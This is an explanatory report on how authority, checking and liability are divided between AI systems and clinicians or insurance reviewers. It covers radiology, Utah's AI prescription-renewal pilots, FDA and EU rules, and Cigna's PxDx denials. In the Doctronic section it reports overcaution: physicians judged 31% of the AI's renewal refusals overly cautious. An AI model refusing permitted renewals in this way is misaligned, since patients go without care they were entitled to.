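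One argument for giving each case to either the AI or a radiologist is that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so mixing the two judgments wastes the strengths of both. In a keynote described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases where it is confident and giving clinicians the rest, with AI advice only when the clinicians are unsure. An experiment with 227 radiologists supports this, since its best rule seldom sent a case to both. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*.

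MASAI and PRAIM are the best evidence for showing radiologists the AI's output. In both, radiologists saw the output and the screening program found more cancers. These radiologists may have done better than those in the experiment because of how the output was displayed. They mostly formed their own view before the AI marked anything, and in PRAIM the AI showed no findings when its confidence was low.

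Radiologists also filtered out many of the AI's false alarms. In MASAI, they were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. If the AI had recalled all of them automatically, it would have caused many more unnecessary tests.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review of 21 studies, found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or triage tool. It warns against using a negative AI result alone to rule out disease, because AI is less sensitive to subtle abnormalities. However, 18 of the studies used past cases and only one was a randomized trial, so the review mainly shows that nobody has properly tested AI working alone.

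Separating the roles also doesn't remove the AI's influence. An AI that prepares a patient's history determines what the radiologist reads first, and may leave out an important fact. The case for separation is strongest for narrow, high-volume tasks such as screening, where a hospital can measure the AI's errors on the cases it would decide. For general radiology, Rajpurkar himself says "we're not there yet". A direct test would randomly assign similar cases to AI advice, MASAI-style triage or full separation, then follow the patients.

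### Deferral in claims review

In claims review, an insurer can use one-sided deferral, in which software can approve requests but must send every possible denial to a person. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows this because it can assign a different penalty to each kind of error. If the penalty for an automated denial is high enough, the system always defers to a person instead of denying a request.

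Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 900 of which meet the plan's criteria:

| | Meets criteria | Fails criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Goes to a reviewer | 116 | 84 | 200 |

Suppose also that reviewers deny 75% of the requests that fail the criteria and 3% of those that meet them. If they reviewed everything, they would wrongly approve 25 requests and wrongly deny 27. With the software, there are 37 wrong approvals (16 by the software and 21 by reviewers) and about three wrong denials. The software adds 12 wrong approvals, prevents about 24 wrong denials and saves 800 reviews.

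Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of the treatment. If a review costs $25, automation saves the insurer $20,000. Without counting the wrong denials it prevents, automation pays for itself if the treatment costs less than $20,000 ÷ 12, or about $1,700. If each wrong denial does $1,000 of harm to a patient, the limit rises to about $3,600. But an insurer that counts only its own money would automate approvals only for treatments under about $560, because a wrong denial that nobody appeals saves it the price of the treatment. Insurers may therefore automate fewer approvals than would be best for patients and insurers together.

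Wrong approvals can also become more common over time. Doctors' offices may learn which phrases get a request approved immediately and use them more freely. If the share of automatic approvals that fail the criteria rose from 2% to 6%, the software would wrongly approve 48 requests instead of 16. The insurer would notice only if it re-reviewed a sample of approvals. Some wrong approvals also hurt patients, for example when the treatment is an unnecessary operation.

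One-sided deferral doesn't guarantee fair denials either. Reviewers know that the software didn't approve any of the requests in their queue, and they may treat this as a recommendation to deny. In the example, they could wrongly deny up to 23% of the valid requests they see without causing more wrong denials overall than full human review would. But those denials would all fall on the 116 patients whose requests the software couldn't clear. These patients may have unusual conditions or incomplete records, and they also wait longest for an answer. An insurer could test whether reviewers are biased toward denial by slipping some requests that the software would have approved into their queue and counting how many they deny.

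## Who has the final say in a diagnosis, and who answers for it?

A clinician usually has the final say in a diagnosis and answers for it if it is wrong, but there are now exceptions. American clinics can screen for diabetic eye disease with AI that doesn't need a doctor to read the images, and Utah is testing AI that renews prescriptions. Where clinicians keep final authority, early experiments suggest that how responsibility is divided affects both how well they diagnose and how harshly jurors judge them.

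### Overriding, checking and paying

The power to override an AI, the duty to check its work and liability for the result can belong to different people. Suppose an AI clears a chest X-ray and the patient turns out to have cancer. The radiologist on shift could have overridden the AI, but under hospital policy she was to open only the scans it flagged, so she had no duty to check this one. The patient might sue her, the hospital or the manufacturer, and a court would have to decide which of them, if any, was at fault.

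Some ways of dividing authority and liability work badly. If a doctor is liable for every AI error but has no time to look for them, the doctor takes the blame without being able to prevent the harm. If a company's software makes the decision but its contract with patients rules out liability, the company has less reason to prevent errors.

### What the FDA regulates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, while the states license clinicians. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The latest guidance on that exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January. Summaries by the law firm Cooley (*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and by the CITI Program, which trains researchers, describe four criteria. Exempt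 software must:

- not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings
- work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines
- support a clinician's decision instead of driving it
- let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software

An AI that reads X-rays is a medical device, even if it gives clear reasons for its output. A language model that suggests diagnoses from written notes may be exempt if it shows the reasons for its suggestions. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software that issues time-critical directives or doesn't show its logic is also likely to face FDA oversight.

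The FDA's new guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The agency will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

The exemption requires that a clinician be able to review the software's reasoning, but not that she actually review it or do so well. This is a weak safeguard by itself, because in the study of o3 described earlier, physicians approved of the reasoning behind most of the model's wrong answers.

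### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, a hospital using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

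Neither article requires a doctor to approve every case. A hospital could comply by having trained staff monitor a screening system and step in when something looks wrong, as long as this oversight is effective for the risks involved. Article 14 also doesn't settle who compensates a patient after an error.

Most medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the date for AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, which include emergency patient triage, the date is now December 2, 2027. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell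 their systems there.

### Eye screening without a doctor

In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician reading the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

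*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 patients. Specificity was 90.7% and sensitivity was 87.2%, so the system cleared about one in eight patients who had the disease.

A specialist examines the patients whom the software refers, so the AI has the final say mainly over those it clears. Screening suits this arrangement because it checks for one disease with two possible results, and the next screening gives another chance to find a case the software missed. The arrangement is poor evidence for letting AI decide what is causing someone's chest pain.

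### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic concerns treatment rather than diagnosis, but it is the clearest example of how authority, checking and liability can fall to different parties. Utah and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced the pilot in January 2026. The 12-month pilot covers about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

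A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in three phases. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In that last phase, the roles would be:

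| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Deciding on a routine renewal | Doctronic's AI |
| Questioning the decision | The pharmacist, who can refer any renewal to a physician |
| Checking decisions | Physicians, on a 5–10% sample |
| Being the named prescriber | A clinician who may never have seen the case |
| Answering to a harmed patient | Doctronic, whom the patient can still sue |

The state agreed not to discipline clinicians whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber. It left patients' legal remedies in place, but Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company is in effect exercising clinical judgment.

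Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They considered 31% of its refusals overly cautious.

The company also reports that at least one physician approved of 97% of the recommended renewals. The review method biased this figure upward, because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a fact it had failed to collect. The state has started an independent review.

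By the 3/*n* rule from the section on testing, a first phase of 250 patients without a serious error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. In a status report about three months into the pilot, the state said it had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the program only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every decision.

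They disagree mainly over what to compare the AI with. Doctronic's system may have only a record of which drugs the patient has received, without kidney tests or blood pressure readings. In its memorandum, the state concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. But it argues that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than existing services. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records, and setting tighter rules for riskier drugs such as blood thinners.

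Utah went further in October 2026 by allowing Nolla Health's app to write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 afterwards and then at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). This time the company met the licensing board first, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

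According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla's AI can move to the next phase only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no patient who shouldn't have the drug. How strict the second condition is depends on how many such patients turn up. If there are only ten among the first 100, an AI that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%.

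Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilots remain subject to federal law. However, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's program.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors diagnose differently depending on who is said to be responsible. They randomly assigned 105 physicians in China to four groups and analyzed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

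Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. They answered first, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2. If the two disagreed, they could change their answer. The groups differed in what the screen told them about responsibility:

| Arrangement | What it meant | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No assignment of responsibility | 59.2% |
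| Full responsibility | The physician alone was accountable | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | The physician and the AI's developers shared accountability equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility | Reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Reminders at points of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Making physicians fully responsible changed almost nothing. Sharing responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy, but the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

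Physicians in the dynamic and equal groups changed their answers more often than those in the other two groups, but only the dynamic group became more accurate. This suggests that the reminders helped physicians choose which advice to accept. If so, the reminders improved trust calibration with little added effort.

However, the experiment needs repeating before a hospital relies on its result. With 24 physicians per group, the benefit could be small or very large. Nobody could be sued over a written case, so the experiment tested statements about responsibility, not real liability. The reminders may also have worked only because they made physicians stop and think. A fifth group, prompted to "check again" without any mention of responsibility, would have tested this. Liu and Wu also didn't compare the groups with GPT-5.2 alone, so the results can't show complementarity.

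The researchers preregistered their plan before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but advised readers to assess the claims carefully.

### How jurors judge an override

Jurors seem to blame a radiologist more for missing something if an AI had found it. In a 2025 study, more than 1,300 American adults read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or chest abnormality. The story had five versions, one without AI and four in which the AI agreed or disagreed with the radiologist (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

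2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist overrode the AI. When the AI had also missed the problem, they judged the radiologist about the same as if there had been no AI, so agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist little protection.

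Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame. In the screening example at the start of this report, half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A juror who knows that can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a flag.

The same research group tested a change in workflow in 2026, with 282 participants and the brain bleed case. The radiologist overrode a correct AI alert, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives the results:

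| What the radiologist did | Participants siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read the scan without AI | 56.3% |
| Read it once, after seeing the AI's alert | 74.7% |
| Read it before the alert and again after it | 52.9% |

Reading the scan twice removed the extra blame, even though the radiologist still missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same harm. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect itself in court without improving its diagnoses. A study of jurors can't show whether a second reading also catches more bleeds.

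Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But if radiologists expect such reactions, they would be afraid to use their power to override AI alerts, even alerts they believe are false, because an unnecessary follow-up scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed.

### Should the clinician always have the last word?

The best argument for leaving final authority with clinicians begins with the information they have that the AI may lack. A patient may tell her doctor that she stopped taking a drug last week, or look much sicker than her blood results suggest. Doctors also answer to licensing boards, which can ask them to explain a decision and can take away their licenses, while a company may point to its terms of service. Finally, patients consent to treatment partly because someone they can question has explained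 the diagnosis. A doctor who thinks the AI is wrong but has no power to overrule it can't honestly recommend the treatment that follows.

The best argument for limiting a doctor's authority to override AI is that overrides can lead to more wrong diagnoses, as several experiments described earlier found. Accountability doesn't require a doctor to make every decision, since the law could make the AI company liable and require it to carry insurance. Patients can also consent to a decision by AI if they know about it and can ask for a person, as Doctronic's patients can.

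Supporters of AI care also argue that it would improve access. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. An executive at Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Poor access is a good reason to let AI act where no clinician is available, but it doesn't justify preventing an available clinician from overriding the AI.

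A hospital could also limit some overrides and keep others. Suppose doctors override an AI in 100 yes-or-no cases and record why:

| Reason for the override | Cases | Doctor right | AI right | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor knew a fact the AI lacked | 30 | 25 | 5 | +20 |
| The doctor read the same evidence differently | 70 | 15 | 55 | −40 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 |

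Banning overrides would avoid a net loss of 20 correct answers. Letting doctors override only when they can name a fact the AI lacked would produce a net gain of 20. The other 70 disagreements could go to a second clinician, who might identify some of the 15 cases where the doctor was right.

Hospitals could collect the facts needed to choose between these policies. The most important is how often overrides are right, sorted by reason and type of case, and judged by people who don't know which answer came from the AI. Hospitals would also have to weigh errors by the harm they do. If overrides based on the same evidence the AI had did more harm than good, and continued to do so after the AI was updated, the case for limiting them would be strong. If doctors' extra knowledge often changed the answer in ways nobody could specify in advance, doctors should keep full authority.

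Two other questions concern patients more directly. Would they still accept a decision by AI after seeing its error rate next to their doctor's? And can someone harmed by such a decision actually get compensation? The first lawsuits over these systems should help answer the second question.

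## Must a human decide before a claim is denied, and is that review real?

A human must usually decide before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. Medicare Advantage rules and a growing number of state laws require a qualified person to review such denials. But a reviewer can sign a denial without opening the patient's file, and the rules mostly don't require insurers to show that anyone read it. In the best-documented dispute, Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

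### Who must decide, and what they must read

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have been allowed to use AI in coverage decisions, but they must judge medical necessity by the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other professional with expertise suited to the service must review any denial based on medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) notes that CMS, which oversees the plans, proposed further safeguards for automated systems but left them out of its April 2025 final rule. Neither that briefing nor KFF's lists a duty to tell patients that AI was involved.

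Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make denials in its managed care plans, but its rules don't mention AI.

States regulate much private insurance. One of the more detailed laws is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which took effect in June. The other rows in the table come from summaries by the Kansas researchers, KFF and PYMNTS (*Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*). A dash means these summaries list no such requirement.

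| State law | Who must decide a denial | What the decision must consider | What the insurer must disclose | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2025) | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | The patient's history and circumstances | – | State agencies |
| Washington SB 5395 (June 2026) | A licensed physician or health professional | The treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | The reviewer's credentials, to the patient; the share of denials aided by AI, to the state | Insurance commissioner |
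| Colorado HB 1139 (2026) | A licensed clinician | The patient's own history, not group data | – | – |
| Alabama SB 63 (October 2026) | Not AI alone | The patient's history and circumstances | Any use of AI in the review | – |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A health care provider, reviewing independently | – | – | – |
| Illinois | A "clinical peer" | – | – | – |
| Maryland HB 820 | – | The patient's history and circumstances | – | State auditors |
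| Nebraska LB 77 | Not AI alone | – | Use of AI, to providers, patients and the public | – |
| Texas SB 815 | Not AI | – | – | Insurance commissioner |

Many patients fall outside these laws. Most workers with health insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF notes that no federal guidance explains what this means when an insurer uses AI. Even so, the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims without assessing each one, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

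In 2025, many insurers also made a voluntary pledge to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. The pledge doesn't cover claims that insurers deny after treatment, and KFF's brief account of it mentions no outside check on whether insurers keep it.

The federal government may override some of the state laws. In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The Trump administration has since asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, while leaving states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. In May 2026, KFF still considered preemption an open question. California has for years had a law that restricts who may deny care but doesn't mention AI, and a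 law like that might be harder to challenge as an AI law.

### How PxDx handled mismatched codes

When a doctor bills Cigna for a test, the bill has a code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of accepted reasons for that test. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

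Accounts differ on what the medical directors did next. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that the directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

That is about 100 hours of work. Some reviews could have been careful even with such a short average, but not many. If a proper review takes six minutes, 100 hours is enough for 1,000 of the 300,000 denials, leaving no time for the rest.

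Cigna called ProPublica's report inaccurate. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that the company said a physician reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time. In an online statement, Cigna adds that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that patients have already received the care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a denied service.

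These points limit the harm, but they don't show how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims that didn't match. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose plan Cigna managed, was billed $350 for a vitamin D test that confirmed he had a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test.

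### Does it matter whether PxDx is AI?

Cigna describes PxDx as "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the usual sense of a set of rules applied to data, though it isn't machine learning. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx involves an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Many of these laws reserve that decision for a qualified person.

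Which law applies can still depend on whether a tool counts as AI. Washington defines AI as technology that uses data to train statistical models, so a fixed list of codes wouldn't count. The state also bars "algorithms", which it doesn't define, from denying care without human review. But that rule covers only prior authorization, so it wouldn't apply to PxDx, which is used after treatment. California's SB 1120 is broader, covering both algorithms and AI, whether the review takes place before, during or after care.

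### Where the lawsuits stand

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that a doctor who merely "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision hasn't made the decision that the patients' plans required. The plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its process complied because medical directors approved or denied the claims. The ruling did not depend on whether PxDx is AI.

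He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of California's older law, under which only a licensed physician or competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

Courts assume at this stage that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna did what they allege. The judge dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the remaining claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, because Cigna had shown that PxDx never processed their bills. The other three could continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA and violated California's unfair competition law.

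Only two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class certification by October 29 and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The trial date is November 30, 2027. The parties are sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which could show what the medical directors saw on their screens and whether they ever opened a file.

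### What fits into a minute

A doctor's signature on a denial doesn't show whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the case or one second. The time available for each case gives a better idea of how closely the doctor could have reviewed it.

Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each case, 50 times as long as the reported PxDx average. If she takes 15 seconds to read the request, 15 to check the plan's criteria and 15 to record her decision, she has 15 seconds left for the patient's record. At 250 words a minute, she can read about 60 words of it. That may be enough to confirm that a chemical peel was cosmetic, but not to judge whether someone with a broken hip needs another week of nursing care.

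She could divide her time unevenly. If a full review takes six minutes and she spends 20 seconds on each of the other cases, she can fully review seven of the 60. This would be reasonable if the other 53 were simple, or if the software recommended approving them. If all 60 are recommended denials that depend on the patient's history, she can't meet Washington's requirement to consider the history in each case.

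Proper review can also cost more than the claim is worth. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review costs $200, paying those claims, as Cigna had before, would be cheaper than reviewing and denying them. A strict rule on human review would therefore probably lead insurers to pay many small claims without review, including some for tests that patients didn't need.

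### What would be evidence of a real review?

Insurers' software can record much of what a reviewer does, but no single measure settles whether the review was real.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | The reviewer had no time to read the file | She may have left the file open while doing something else |
| Records opened | Nobody opened the notes that mattered | Opening a note isn't reading it |
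| Disagreement with the software | Whether reviewers ever change the result | A low rate can mean good software or careless review |
| Agreement with blind re-review | Whether the decisions were right | Accurate software can produce right decisions with no review at all |

Time and access logs are better at disproving that a real review took place than at proving it. If nobody opened the patient's notes and the request didn't include the relevant facts, the reviewer couldn't have considered those facts.

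The disagreement rate is the easiest figure to misread, because it depends on both how often the software is wrong and how often the reviewer notices:

disagreement rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those the reviewer catches

(This leaves out cases where the reviewer overturns a correct denial.) Suppose two insurers each have software that recommends 1,000 denials:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
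|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations the reviewer catches | 20 (80%) | 20 (10%) |
| Disagreement rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong denials that reach patients | 5 | 180 |

Both insurers could truthfully report that their doctors overrule the software 2% of the time, but blind re-review would reveal the difference between them. If independent clinicians reviewed a random sample of 300 of each insurer's 980 signed denials, they would find, on average, about two wrong denials at Insurer A and about 55 at Insurer B.

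Re-review can also miss a doctor who approves recommendations without checking them. If only five of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a doctor who signed everything would be right 995 times. Seeded errors, described in the section on testing, would show whether she is paying attention.

Even with software that accurate, an insurer has reasons to have its doctors read the files. Patients' plans and state laws may entitle them to a doctor's decision. The software can also get worse after an update or a change in the criteria, and a doctor who has stopped reading the files won't notice.

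### What reviewers gain by agreeing

According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says the directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

Both could be true, but a reviewer can face pressure to deny even if nobody rewards denials. If confirming a denial takes one click and overturning it takes six minutes of reading the file, a reviewer judged on speed has a reason to confirm. With a quota of 60 cases an hour, each full review takes the time allotted to six cases. Discipline like that alleged in the nH Predict case can add to this pressure. So can paying the reviewing company based on savings, as Medicare's WISeR pilot does.

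An insurer could reduce the pressure by making a denial take at least as much work as an approval, for example by requiring the reviewer to cite the page of the record that supports the denial. It could also judge reviewers by how often blind re-review confirms their decisions rather than by how many they complete.

### Where the parties disagree

Few of the parties openly defend letting software deny care on medical grounds with no human involved, but they disagree about what the human has to do. Insurers emphasize speed and point out that they use automation mostly to approve. In a survey by state insurance regulators that the Kansas researchers cite, 68% of companies selling individual major medical coverage were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12% were using or exploring it to deny them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx,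 told ProPublica that having doctors review every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors.

Physicians' groups want a clinician to examine each case. The Washington State Medical Association helped develop SB 5395 with the state's hospital association and a surgical group (WSMA, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have sworn to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). But Cigna's medical directors are physicians too, so a medical license doesn't guarantee a careful review. Doctors and hospitals also earn more when insurers approve more care. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 61% of physicians were concerned that insurers' AI was increasing denials, but that figure doesn't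 measure the number of denials.

The Medicare Rights Center, a patient advocacy group, argues that AI isn't ready for high-stakes decisions without monitoring, or when nobody can check, reproduce or explain its results.

Regulators mostly accept AI as long as insurers remain responsible for the decisions. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin, under which insurers should test and audit their systems and regulators can ask for the results. When ProPublica described PxDx to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator replied that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx denials. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients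 to appeal, so those results are weak evidence about the other 95%.

### Could Washington's reports settle it?

By October 1 each year, starting in 2026, Washington's larger health insurers must tell the insurance commissioner what percentage of their prior authorization denials were "aided by artificial intelligence". These figures will show how widely insurers use AI in denials, but not whether anyone reviewed the denials properly.

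The law doesn't define "aided". An insurer could report 100% if its AI summarizes every file for a doctor who then reads it carefully. Another could report 0% even if its doctors sign batches of denials from a fixed list of codes, because the list isn't AI under the state's definition. The first reports cover the previous plan year, before the new rules on human review took effect. The public may not see the percentages, because the commissioner doesn't have to publish them.

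Two other parts of the law may be more useful. Insurers must make their policies and procedures for using AI available for audit, and the commissioner may request additional information from the insurers that report. The commissioner could ask for the median time per denial, the share of denials where someone opened the patient's record, and how often reviewers overruled the software, with separate figures for denials made with and without AI's help. If the commissioner also had independent clinicians re-review a random sample from each group, the state could find out whether the doctors signing these denials are catching the software's mistakes.
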